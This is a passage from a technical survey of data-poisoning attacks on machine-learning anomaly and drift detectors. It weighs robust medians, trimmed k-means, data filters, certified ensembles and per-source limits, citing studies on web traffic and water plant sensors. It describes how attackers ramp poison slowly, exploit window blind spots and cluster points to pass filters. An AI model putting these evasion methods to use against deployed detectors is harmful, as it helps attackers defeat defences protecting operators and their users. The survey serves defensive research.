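Operators usually have information that the detector lacks. They may know which account sent an input, when it arrived, what happened afterwards and what is physically possible. For example, staff at a ticket shop know that a concert went on sale at nine o'clock, and they can check whether unusual requests ended in paid orders.

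The argument still applies to these facts, because each is just another input. If the operator adds them to the record, the attacker has to fake a longer record. But some facts are much harder to fake than others. Timing is probably the easiest, because sale dates are public and an attacker can wait for one. How hard it is to fake sources depends on the system. Anyone can open hundreds of free accounts, but a bank verifies its customers (the next section covers limits on each source).

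Sensor readings that obey physical limits can be very hard to fake. If a tank fills, the water must have come through a pipe, and a meter on that pipe should show it. This helps only if the detector has learned the relation between water level and flow tightly enough and the attacker doesn't also control the meter. At the water treatment plant, extra sensors blocked some poisoning attacks in the 2020 study but did not in 2021.

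Later outcomes can expose an intrusion and prompt the operator to restore an older model, but only after the first intrusions have succeeded. For example, a bank may learn after some weeks that its detector missed a fraudulent payment. But the poison that moved the detector's boundary may consist of genuine, fully paid purchases, and a reviewer who examines each one will correctly label it harmless.

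### Possible changes and likely changes

Almost any stream of inputs could result from a harmless change, so the second premise is easy to satisfy. An operator can still ask how often harmless changes look like the one observed.

Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a rule for face templates that flags successive updates in nearly the same direction. A person could age in a way that produces the same pattern, but most people don't. Suppose that one template change in 100 is an attack, and that the rule catches nearly all attacks but also flags 5% of honest changes. Then about one alarm in six is a real attack, which is enough to justify asking the user for a PIN but hardly enough to justify locking the account.

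An attacker who knows the rule can imitate a more common kind of change, but this limits where he can move the centroid. To move it towards an exploit, he needs points on the exploit's side of it. If honest traffic rarely drifts that way, such movement is evidence of poisoning, provided the operator knows which directions are dangerous. If such drift is common, the attacker can hide more easily and may also need little poison, because honest traffic also moves the centroid towards the exploit.

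### How different the inputs must be

The third premise is a mathematical fact. Let $P$ be the distribution of the whole record under an honest change and $Q$ its distribution under an attack. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. If honest changes and attacks are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate that any test can achieve is

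$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \|P - Q\|_{TV}\right)$$

When $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the distance is 0 and no test can do better than a coin toss, however much data it uses.

Testing many inputs together can reveal an attacker's slightly imperfect imitation of honest drift. Suppose one Gaussian feature averages 0.1 standard deviations higher under the attack than it would under the honest change. The best test on a single input is wrong 48% of the time, but with 1,000 independent inputs the error rate falls to about 6%. The attacker therefore has to imitate the whole stream, including its order and correlations, and not just make each input look plausible. However, this test requires the operator to know exactly what the honest change would have looked like.

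In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to explain why small shifts are hard to detect. They tested whether more than 20 existing methods could tell shifted photographs from ordinary ones, and concluded that methods without labels fail when the shift is subtle. The subtle shifts included new photographs collected by the original procedure and images regenerated with AI. A simple nearest-neighbour baseline had a ROC-AUC of 0.54 on these shifts, barely better than guessing, and 0.75 on obvious ones such as blur or paintings.

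The paper's method needs a set of images known to be ordinary and an unlabelled pool that mixes ordinary and shifted ones. With half the pool shifted, it reached 0.98 on the subtle shifts. With 5% shifted, its average over subtle and obvious shifts fell from 0.98 to 0.92, which is still good. These results concern single images and involve no attacker, so they measure how well a method can detect a shift, not whether it can identify the cause.

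### How drift detectors work

Drift detectors pool many inputs before deciding whether the data has drifted. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) explains that many of them monitor a model's error rate and therefore need true labels, while others compare only the inputs. An unsupervised system has no labels, so it has to use the second kind.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduces ADWIN, a method that monitors the mean of a single number, such as the anomaly score. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and, after each new one, tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

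The growth makes the test more sensitive. For values between 0 and 1, a standard bound requires the two halves of a 1,000-value window to differ by 0.12 if a single comparison is to have at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. With 100,000 values, a difference of 0.012 is enough. (ADWIN makes many comparisons, so its real thresholds are somewhat higher.)

Under a steady drift of $b$ per value, the means of the two halves of a window of length $W$ differ by $bW/2$, while ADWIN's detection threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{W}$. The difference reaches the threshold when $W$ is roughly proportional to $b^{-2/3}$. According to Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, the error in ADWIN's estimate of the current mean is then of order $b^{1/3}$, so a drift 1,000 times slower produces about a tenth of the error. They also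 say that the original analysis of ADWIN's false alarms and misses isn't strictly correct.

Two-sample tests compare whole distributions instead of averages. The best-known measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define as the largest difference between the averages of any function from a chosen family on the two distributions. With a kernel $k$, it has a simple form:

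$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E\,k(x,x') + E\,k(y,y') - 2\,E\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from $Q$. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so the test can detect changes that don't affect the mean. Suppose the harmless data follow $P$ and an attacker supplies a share ν of the stream, drawn from $Q$. The MMD between clean and poisoned data is then $\nu \cdot \text{MMD}(P,Q)$. If the attacker halves ν, the MMD also halves, and the operator needs about four times as much data to detect the poisoning.

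Both methods can show that the data have changed, but not why. ADWIN may even help an attacker, because when it detects drift caused by poisoning, it automatically discards the older, cleaner data and keeps its estimate close to the current, poisoned mean.

### Why small steps can pass

Suppose harmless points are spread evenly over a disc, and an attacker starts sending 10% of the traffic, all of it at one point on the disc's edge. The mean of the incoming data moves towards that point by about 0.1 radii. Along that direction, the means of two neighbouring windows of 1,000 points would typically differ by chance by only about 0.022 radii, so an operator who compares them can easily notice the sudden start.

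If the attacker instead raises his share evenly from 0 to 10% over 20,000 points, the total shift is the same as before. But neighbouring windows differ by only about 0.005 radii, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

Comparing data over a longer period solves this particular problem. The last 10,000 points of the ramp differ from the 10,000 before the attack by about 0.075 radii, with a random error of only 0.007. A comparison with a stored sample of clean data would also reveal the shift. But an honest drift of 0.075 radii would raise the same alarm, and on a stream that keeps changing, a comparison with old data soon raises one even without an attack. A test sensitive enough to detect slow poisoning also detects slow honest drift, and someone has to investigate both.

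### Changes that window comparisons cannot find

Some changes escape even with unlimited data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which ones a detector misses when it compares two windows of data. If the windows are neighbours of length $l$, any pattern that repeats every $l$ points or hours escapes, because each window contains one full cycle and therefore the same mixture of data. The blind spots depend on how the detector picks its reference data:

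| Reference data | Changes that escape a current window of length $l$ |
|---|---|
| The previous window, also of length $l$ | Any pattern that repeats with period $l$ |
| A fixed initial period | A later pattern with period $l$ whose average matches the initial period |
| Everything before the current window | Any change during the initial period, if the data then stay constant at its average |

If the detector compares data only in whole chunks, any change inside a chunk escapes too.

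Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 points, using an MMD test with current windows of 100 points. They recorded the smallest p-value in each stream, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. On a repeating stream, the smallest p-value from the detector with two sliding windows was at least 0.27 in 90% of runs, so it detected no change in those runs. Detectors with a growing reference had smallest p-values near zero on the same stream. The theory correctly predicted nearly all the results.

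Their attacker designs the entire stream, which is far more power than controlling a share ν of it. A hidden pattern may also be useless for moving a centroid. If a pattern repeats every $l$ points, every window of length $l$ has the same average, so a centroid computed from such a window does not move. The attacker gains something only if the model learns from a shorter window than the drift detector compares. For example, if the detector compares whole weeks but the model learns from the last day, poison that arrives every Monday can move the model on Mondays without causing a difference between weeks.

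One fairly simple remedy is to combine detectors with different windows, because a change then goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. Another is to test for any change within a single block of data, which entirely avoids the weakness of comparing two windows. The choice of measure also matters because a test that examines each feature separately misses a change in the correlation between two features.

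Hinder and colleagues also used the blind spot to look for leaks in a water supply network, where pressure readings follow daily and weekly cycles. The detector flagged weekends when its windows were one day long, but mainly flagged the leak when they were one week long. Separating expected change from unexpected change took the operator's knowledge of timing, because the readings alone weren't enough. One-week windows would also help an attacker whose changes followed the weekly cycle.

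### Detectors designed with an attacker in mind

Two earlier studies tried to deal with adversarial drift directly. Both tested classifiers, which need labels at some stage, and the models are now dated.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, split the features between a public model, which users and attackers can query, and a hidden model, whose predictions never leave the system. An attacker who has learned to evade the public model often fails to evade the hidden one, so the two models disagree more often during an attack.

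They explain the idea with two features. A legitimate input has the value 1 on both, and a malicious input has 0 on both. If the public model uses both features, the attacker learns by probing that both matter and sends an input with two 1s, which is identical to a legitimate one. Retraining on these features can no longer help, which illustrates the third premise. If the public model uses only one feature, the attacker learns to set it to 1 but learns nothing about the other, so a hidden model that uses the other feature may still detect the attack.

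The researchers simulated a stream of 20,000 inputs on each of four datasets, with an attack starting halfway. An earlier drift detector that counts inputs near the classifier's boundary missed all four attacks because the attacker avoided that region. With the hidden model, the system raised an alarm in all four cases. It then used labels for 2.5–5% of the inputs to confirm the drift and retrain. Overall accuracy was 85–97%, compared with 69–74% without any response.

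These are good results against evasion, and they show that the hidden model can detect an attack. But the legitimate data in the simulations never drifted, so the experiment does not show whether the model can distinguish an attack from honest drift. Honest drift would also increase disagreement if it changed how the two sets of features relate.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that existing detectors can't distinguish real from adversarial drift. False data can cause a classifier to adapt when nothing has changed, or prevent it from adapting when something has. Their detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the stream and monitors the trend in its reconstruction error. It limits the influence of extreme points and ignores features that look corrupted.

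The detector was tested on 12 labelled streams, either by giving 5–25% of the points wrong labels or by inserting 10–100 false groups of 250 points each. It ranked ahead of five other detectors on every stream in both tests. But the wrong labels were random and the false groups came from data generators, so neither attack was tuned to this detector. The approach also assumes that attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data, while real drift becomes more and more common. An attacker who slowly raises the share of poisoned data would therefore look like real drift, and a small group of new customers could look like an attack.

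### Following change and resisting attack

The argument's conclusion applies to a detector that adapts to every plausible change. An operator can make it adapt more slowly, most simply by lengthening its window, but this also slows its response to honest drift.

Take the fixed window of $n$ points under the average-out rule. Suppose the harmless mean jumps by $g$ radii, a small enough distance that the detector still accepts essentially all the new points. Each point closes a share $1/n$ of the remaining gap, so after $i$ points the expected gap is

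$$g\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^i$$

Half of the gap closes after about $0.69n$ points, since $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An attacker with full control needs $n$ points for each radius of displacement, and one with a limited share of the data cannot exceed a displacement of $\nu/(1-\nu)$.

| Window $n$ | Points to close half an honest gap | Attacker's points per radius, full control | Ceiling in radii at ν = 0.1 |
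|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 69,300 | 100,000 | 0.11 |

A longer window slows poisoning and adaptation to honest drift by the same factor, and it leaves the attacker's ceiling unchanged. At the 14,500 requests a day that Kloft and Laskov's web site received, half of a gap caused by honest drift closes in about 70 minutes with a window of 1,000 and in nearly five days with a window of 100,000. An attacker with 10% of the incoming traffic reaches half of his ceiling after about $0.77n$ incoming points, or a little over five days with the longer window. The extra time helps the operator only if someone examines the data before that time runs out.

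The two speeds are so similar because a 10% attacker affects the centroid almost exactly as an honest shift of 0.11 radii would. An operator who wants the centroid to follow honest shifts of up to $g$ radii must accept that an attacker with a share of $g/(1+g)$ can produce the same displacement. The full distributions still differ if the honest shift moves every point a little while the attacker puts 10% of the points in one place. A two-sample test could detect that difference, but it couldn't distinguish the attack from a new honest group that supplies 10% of the traffic at the same place.

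A growing memory hinders an attacker with a distant target far more than a fixed window does, but it adapts more slowly to honest change. After an honest jump, it needs $n$ points to close half the gap and $9n$ to close 90%, whereas a fixed window closes 90% in $2.3n$. Against targets as close as the web exploits, the growing memory still adapts slowly but gives almost no extra protection.

The acceptance rule makes the trade-off worse for sudden changes, because it rejects honest traffic that has shifted far at once but accepts traffic from an attacker who moves in small steps.

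An operator can instead limit how far the detector may move from a vetted centroid without human approval. In the web-traffic study, a limit of 0.12 radii would have blocked 15 of the 20 exploits, regardless of the attacker's share of the data or how long the attack lasted. The same limit would also stop the detector from following any larger honest drift until someone had reviewed the data and judged it harmless.

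## Robust estimation, data filtering and other defences

Most other defences try to be more selective than a fixed limit on how far the centroid can move. Some reduce the influence of unusual points or remove them before training, while others restrict who can supply data and how soon the model learns from it.

### Medians and means in many dimensions

Suppose an attacker supplies 10% of a Gaussian sample with standard deviation 1 and can place his points anywhere. The mean moves by a tenth of their distance, so there is no limit to how far he can push it. The median moves furthest if all his points lie on one side. It then sits where 50/90, or 55.6%, of the clean points lie below it, which is only 0.14 standard deviations from the centre. For a share ν, the largest shift is

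$$\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\nu)}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share of Gaussian data into a position. This gives 0.32 at ν = 20% and 0.97 at 40%, and there is no limit from 50% upwards.

No other estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14 here. If two Gaussians have means 0.28 apart, an attacker can mix 10% poison into each so that the two mixtures are identical. Any estimator must then give the same answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.14 for one of them.

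The median's protection weakens in high dimensions. If the operator takes the median of each of $d$ coordinates separately, 10% poison can push every coordinate at once, for a total shift of up to $0.14\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations, or 3.2 in 512 dimensions. The spatial median, which ANTIDOTE uses for centring, does slightly better. Every point pulls on it with equal strength regardless of distance, and the same fraction of poison moves it by about $0.11\sqrt{d}$.

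A typical clean point is about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, so a sphere that accepts most clean points has roughly that radius. The spatial median therefore moves by about 0.11 radii. This almost equals the maximum shift, $\nu/(1-\nu)$, for an ordinary mean with an acceptance rule, so in high dimension a median adds almost no protection to a centroid detector that already has a clean start and an acceptance rule.

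Modern robust estimators do better because poison that moves the mean also adds variance. If the poison's mean lies a distance $\Delta$ from the clean mean, it shifts the overall mean by $\delta = \nu\Delta$ and adds a variance of

$$\nu(1-\nu)\Delta^2 = \frac{1-\nu}{\nu}\,\delta^2$$

in that direction. With ν = 10%, a shift of one standard deviation adds 9 to a variance that should be 1. The estimator finds the direction with the largest variance, removes the points furthest out along it, and repeats until no direction has too much. If it stops when every variance is at most $1+\lambda$, and the removals have hardly changed the clean points, the remaining poison can shift the mean by at most

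$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu(\nu+\lambda)}{1-\nu}}$$

With λ = 0.2, this is 0.18 standard deviations in any number of dimensions. In 512 dimensions it is about 0.008 radii, compared with 0.11 for the spatial median. Efficient algorithms of this kind date from 2016. For Gaussian data with a known covariance, their error is of order $\nu\sqrt{\log(1/\nu)}$, regardless of dimension. If the operator knows only that no direction has a variance above $\sigma^2$, the guarantee weakens to order $\sigma\sqrt{\nu}$.

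These guarantees need a lot of data. With 1,000 clean points in 512 dimensions, chance alone raises the largest measured variance from 1 to about 2.9, and keeping it below 1.2 takes roughly 56,000 points. A window that long makes the detector slow to follow benign drift. The operator must also know how much clean data vary, which is hard with real embeddings because they form clusters. A legitimate new group of points adds variance just as poison does, so the estimator may remove it.

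### Trimmed *k*-means and small groups

*k*-medians clustering is only slightly more robust than *k*-means. In *Robustness and Outliers*, García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues note that a single very distant point can still break *k*-medians. They describe trimmed *k*-means, which leaves a fixed share $t$ of the points out of the clustering.

The algorithm starts from $k$ random centres and drops the share $t$ of points that lie furthest from their nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of the remaining points assigned to it. Each round considers all points again, so a point dropped early can return. When the centres stop moving, the algorithm tries another random start, and it keeps the result with the smallest sum of squared distances. It can drop both distant points and points that form a bridge between clusters.

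In the earlier example with 100 points at 0 and 100 at 10, an attacker could merge the two groups by adding 15 points at 30 or a single point at 82. With $t$ = 10%, the attacker needs 36 points at 30. Even if the points can be arbitrarily far away, the attacker needs 23, because the algorithm drops 22 of them. This fits a general result García-Escudero and colleagues report, that the breakdown point for well-separated clusters is about equal to the trimmed share.

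Trimming a fraction $t$ of the samples as protection against poisoning assumes that the attacker supplies less than $t$ of them and that every real cluster is larger than $t$. If a new malware family makes up 5% of the samples and lies far from the known families, trimming 10% can remove all of it. García-Escudero and colleagues therefore advise keeping $t$ below the size of the smallest cluster of interest. Hennig considers the smallest valid cluster size one of the easier settings for a user to interpret, but it also determines how much poison the method can withstand.

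### Filtering the training data

A data filter scores the training points, removes the most unusual ones and passes the rest to the model. The filter is itself an anomaly detector, so it must learn from data what is normal. If it learns from the incoming data, an attacker can poison it too. For a centroid detector, a filter that removes points too far from the mean applies the same test as the detector's acceptance rule.

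Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, trained their poisoning filter on a small set of vetted data. They tested it on linear classifiers, which are now dated and, unlike anomaly detectors, learn from labels. On images of the digits 1 and 7, poison amounting to 20% of the training set raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1% without the filter, but only to about 7% with it. On clean data, the best-performing filtering method raised the error rate only from 3.7% to 3.9%.

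However, the vetted set contained 800 images, as many as the clean training set. An operator with that many vetted images could have trained on them. The filter would be more useful if a few vetted points could protect a much larger stream, but these experiments didn't test that. The attack also wasn't designed to evade the filter, and its points were far from the real data. When Paudice and colleagues instead gave randomly chosen emails the wrong label, the damage was smaller but the filter prevented less of it. At 20% poison, the error on spam was 18.0% without the filter and 14.9% with it.

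Cretu and colleagues (2008) trained separate models on different slices of time and had them vote on which data to keep. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) describes their scheme as significantly improving the quality of unlabelled training data. Voting works if attacks are brief. If an operator trains one model on each hour of a day, a three-hour attack contaminates three of the 24 models, and the other 21 can outvote them. But if an attacker steadily sends a small amount of malicious traffic, it appears in every slice, and all 24 models may learn it as normal. The vote can also remove legitimate traffic that appears in only one or two slices, such as nightly backups.

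Another method, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much each training example harms a model's accuracy and discards the most harmful ones. Its developers used it to protect spam filters. Paudice and colleagues object that retraining the model for every example takes too much computation. The method also needs labelled test data, which an unsupervised system lacks. It would probably miss gradual poisoning, in which each point moves the model no more than a harmless point could.

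### Poison that passes the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker takes the filter into account. They used five filters, which scored points by:

- distance from the centroid of their class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two centroids
- distance from a PCA subspace
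- distance from their fifth-nearest neighbour
- how badly a first model, trained on all the data, fitted them

Each filter removed 5% of the points in each class, so it could have removed all of the poison, which amounted to 3% of the clean data. The attack still raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The same filters stopped earlier attacks, which did not account for filtering.

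The first of the attack's two ideas is to put the poison in tight groups. The nearest-neighbour filter treats a point with several close neighbours as normal, even if the whole group lies far from the real data. A tight group can also pull a direction of the PCA subspace towards itself, or cause the first model to fit it. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the classifiers they studied, poison at two locations, one per class, can produce any model that a more scattered attack could, provided the region of acceptable points is fixed and convex in each class.

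Attackers can get poisoned points past a centroid-based filter, though not by grouping them tightly. Poisoning 3% of the data barely moves a centroid, so an attacker can work out in advance which region the filter will accept and choose the most damaging points inside it.

A vetted reference set would help against poison points that act as each other's neighbours, because a nearest-neighbour filter could compare new points only with vetted ones. It would help much less against attacks on a centroid filter, which accepts almost the same region whether it learns from clean or slightly poisoned data. Attacks that Koh and colleagues designed using the clean region still worked.

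Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the learning method. When he guessed the learning method slightly wrong, the filter based on the first model reduced the damage significantly. The exact error rates are therefore a poor guide to how an unsupervised detector would fare against an attacker without this knowledge, but the weakness doesn't depend on labels. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) also attributes the failure of such filters to their assumption that poison lies far from clean data. The gradual attack on a centroid doesn't fit that assumption, because every poisoned point lies inside the boundary from the start.

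### Evaluations from 2026

More recent studies test anomaly detectors directly, although with weaker attackers. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, developed a filter that needs neither vetted data nor an estimate of how much of the data is bad. It trains a simple autoencoder for only ten rounds and records how closely each point's reconstruction matches the original after each round. Reconstructions of anomalies tend to fluctuate differently from those of normal points, so the filter uses an isolation forest to flag points with unusual amounts of fluctuation, then removes them.

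The filter raised F1 by an average of 11.2% across eight detectors and ten datasets. It worked poorly when contamination was high, and it sometimes made one detector, DAGMM, worse. The contamination consisted of ordinary anomalies from each dataset, not points designed to pass the filter. An attacker who knew the method could look for poison points whose reconstructions fluctuate like those of normal points.

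The filter kept at least 90% of the normal points, but it removed some even when the data contained no anomalies. Losing 10% of the normal points can more than double the false positive rate α. Suppose a filter removes the outermost 10% of a Gaussian sample with standard deviation 1, and the operator then sets the boundary at 1.96 times the standard deviation of the remaining points. The standard deviation falls to 0.79, the boundary moves in from 1.96 to 1.55, and α rises from 5% to 12%.

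Instead of cleaning the data, an operator can choose a detector that tolerates contamination. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 detectors on data from SWaT, the water treatment plant used in the autoencoder poisoning studies. They inserted recorded attacks into the normal training data, in amounts equal to 1–10% of it, or added noise to some of the normal records. These are eight of the detectors:

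| Detector | F1 after clean training | Lowest F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (30 consecutive readings at a time) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder (single readings) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| KNN (distance to the fifth-nearest training point) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MCD (distance from a robustly estimated centre) | 0.73 | 0.60 |

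Detectors that compare a point with its neighbours, such as LOF and KNN, did best or nearly best on clean data and worst on contaminated data. Inserting just 1% reduced LOF from 0.88 to about 0.40 and KNN from 0.85 to about 0.34. An inserted attack makes similar attacks look normal, and these detectors do not average out its effect. The way Ozbek and colleagues split the data probably exaggerated the drop. They assigned individual readings to training and test sets at random, so an inserted reading could come from the same attack as a test reading, perhaps only moments apart.

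MCD lost more than PCA and the one-class SVM did, even though it estimates its centre and covariance from the most compact part of the data, which should help it resist contamination. A method's robustness in theory is a poor guide to how a whole detector will perform with particular settings.

PCA's good result doesn't contradict its failure on the Abilene network. The attacker there added variance along a chosen route, whereas Ozbek and colleagues inserted existing attacks that were not designed to rotate PCA's subspace. The same caveat applies to the isolation forest, which a concentrated group of points can affect more than scattered ones. Ozbek and colleagues also recalibrated every threshold on clean, labelled data, which few operators have. On clean data, PCA's F1 was 0.07 lower than the LSTM autoencoder's. Neither 2026 study let normal behaviour drift between training and testing,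 so they don't measure how much legitimate change each choice would miss.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a given size can do more than a stated amount of damage. The ceiling on a centroid's displacement is a simple example, provided its assumptions hold. For classifiers, Koh and colleagues describe 2017 work by Steinhardt and others that calculated upper limits on the damage any attack could do despite their two centroid filters. It produced useful certificates for two image datasets, but spam and film reviews remained more vulnerable. Paudice and colleagues caution that the limit applies to the loss that training minimises, which is a substitute for the error rate, and may be quite loose.

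*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* lists ensembles among the methods of robust training. Counting an ensemble's votes can provide a certificate of robustness. Suppose an operator divides the training data into 51 parts, using a rule that depends only on each point's content, and trains a separate detector on each part. An injected point then affects only one detector. If 41 detectors flag an intrusion and 10 accept it, the attacker needs at least 16 injected points for a majority to accept it, wherever he puts them. Each detector needs its own window and threshold, or one point could affect several of them.

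The proof doesn't require the poison to look unusual, which is a big advantage over filtering. But it covers a fixed number of poisoned points rather than a share of the traffic. On the web site whose traffic Kloft and Laskov recorded, 15 requests were about 0.1% of a day's total, and an attacker could send that many in a few minutes. Using more detectors would tolerate more poison, but each detector would learn from less data. A new legitimate group of 100 requests gives each of the 51 detectors only about two examples, so most detectors may still reject the group.

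Randomised smoothing, mentioned in the same paper, adds random noise during training and combines the resulting models, which limits how much a small change to the data can affect the combined result. This guarantee weakens as the attacker's change grows, and the noise also blurs small legitimate changes.

### Controlling the supply of data

Operators can also counter poisoning from outside the model with the measures below, but nearly all of these make the detector miss some legitimate change.

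| Measure | Effect on poisoning | Legitimate change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per source | Lowers the injected share if identities are expensive | Change that comes from a few busy sources |
| Vetted reference points in every training set | Lowers the attacker's weight in the model | A fixed fraction of every change |
| Delayed learning | Slows the attack | Every change, for the length of the delay |
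| Rollback | Undoes progress, so the attacker has to start again | Whatever the model has learned since the saved copy |
| Human review, drift alarms and false-positive limits | Only reveal the attack until someone acts | None, unless the response is to stop learning |

**Limits per source.** The ceiling $\nu/(1-\nu)$ is simply the ratio of injected to harmless points. If the operator learns from at most $c$ points per source a day, and $H$ harmless points arrive, an attacker who needs a displacement $D$ must control at least

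$$s = \frac{D\,H}{c}$$

sources. For the hardest exploit in the web-traffic study, $D$ was 0.179 and $H$ was about 14,500. A single computer could send the required traffic, but with a limit of ten requests per address the attacker needs about 260 addresses. For the easiest exploit, he needs 85.

Limiting how much the detector learns from each source helps only if additional identities are hard to get, because the system counts every free account or infected computer as a separate source. A limit per verified customer or company-issued device is much stronger than a limit per account. Limits can also harm legitimate users. With a limit of ten requests a day per internet address, the detector learns very little from a company whose 5,000 employees share one address, and it may keep flagging them long after their behaviour has changed.

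**A fixed reference set.** The operator can keep a set of vetted points in the training data permanently. Suppose they always make up a share $w$ of the weight in the centroid. The attacker's share of the total weight then falls from ν to $(1-w)\nu$, and his ceiling becomes

$$D = \frac{(1-w)\nu}{1-(1-w)\nu}$$

With ν = 15% and $w$ = 50%, the ceiling on the centroid's displacement falls from 0.18 to 0.08 radii. Even an attacker who controls all the incoming data can't move the centroid by more than one radius. But the centroid also follows only half of any legitimate shift, however long the operator waits. The operator therefore has to update the reference set as normal behaviour changes, and if poisoned data gets into that set, the defence helps the attacker.

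The operator can also test each new model on vetted data before deploying it. To pass, the model must accept a set of normal inputs and reject a set of known attacks. This can reveal poisoning without slowing adaptation, but only if the attacker's target resembles something in the test set.

Delaying learning by a week gives fraud reports and other outcomes time to arrive, so the operator can remove known bad points before training. Without this filtering, the delay only postpones the attack by a week and doesn't reduce its maximum effect. If normal behaviour drifts by 0.01 radii a day, the delay also leaves the model a further 0.07 radii behind. For the ticket shop, even a day's delay may be too long, because the sale could be over before the detector trains on data from it.

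Rolling back to a saved model removes any poison that arrived after the save. Doing this on a schedule can also limit an attack. In the web-traffic study, an attacker with 16% of the traffic needed about 3,340 incoming requests to move the centroid by 0.179 radii when the window was 1,000. If the detector returned to a vetted copy every 2,000 requests, the attacker would move the centroid only about 0.155 radii before each rollback. But each rollback would also erase the detector's adjustments to legitimate changes in traffic.

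An operator who restores an old model only after discovering an attack needs a copy made before the attack began. If the displacement grew steadily for 60 days and the operator kept daily copies for 30, the oldest copy would already contain half the displacement.

An alternative is to repair the current model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, lists retraining, fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of a network) as ways to do this. It notes that researchers had tested these methods mainly against backdoors, and that a customer who can only query someone else's model may not be able to repair it.

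If the operator knows which input the attacker wanted the model to misjudge, the repair can be more precise. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes a method that removes the training points with unusually strong influence on that input, retrains the model and measures the influence again. Removing fewer points at a time preserves more clean data but takes more rounds. The paper also mentions that once a person has examined the target, they can more simply add a rule that corrects the model's answer for that input, without changing the training data. In an anomaly detector, such a rule would block the discovered exploit, but the boundary shifted by the poisoning could still let others through.

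A human reviewer may notice poison that automated filters miss. Koh and colleagues, for example, point out that their poisoned word counts might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. But at ten seconds per request, checking a day's 14,500 requests would take about 40 hours, and poison made of harmless requests would still pass. It is more useful to show the reviewer which accepted points have moved the centroid most since the last vetted copy, grouped by source and direction. Fifty harmless requests become suspicious as a group if they all come from newly created accounts and pull the centroid towards a known exploit.
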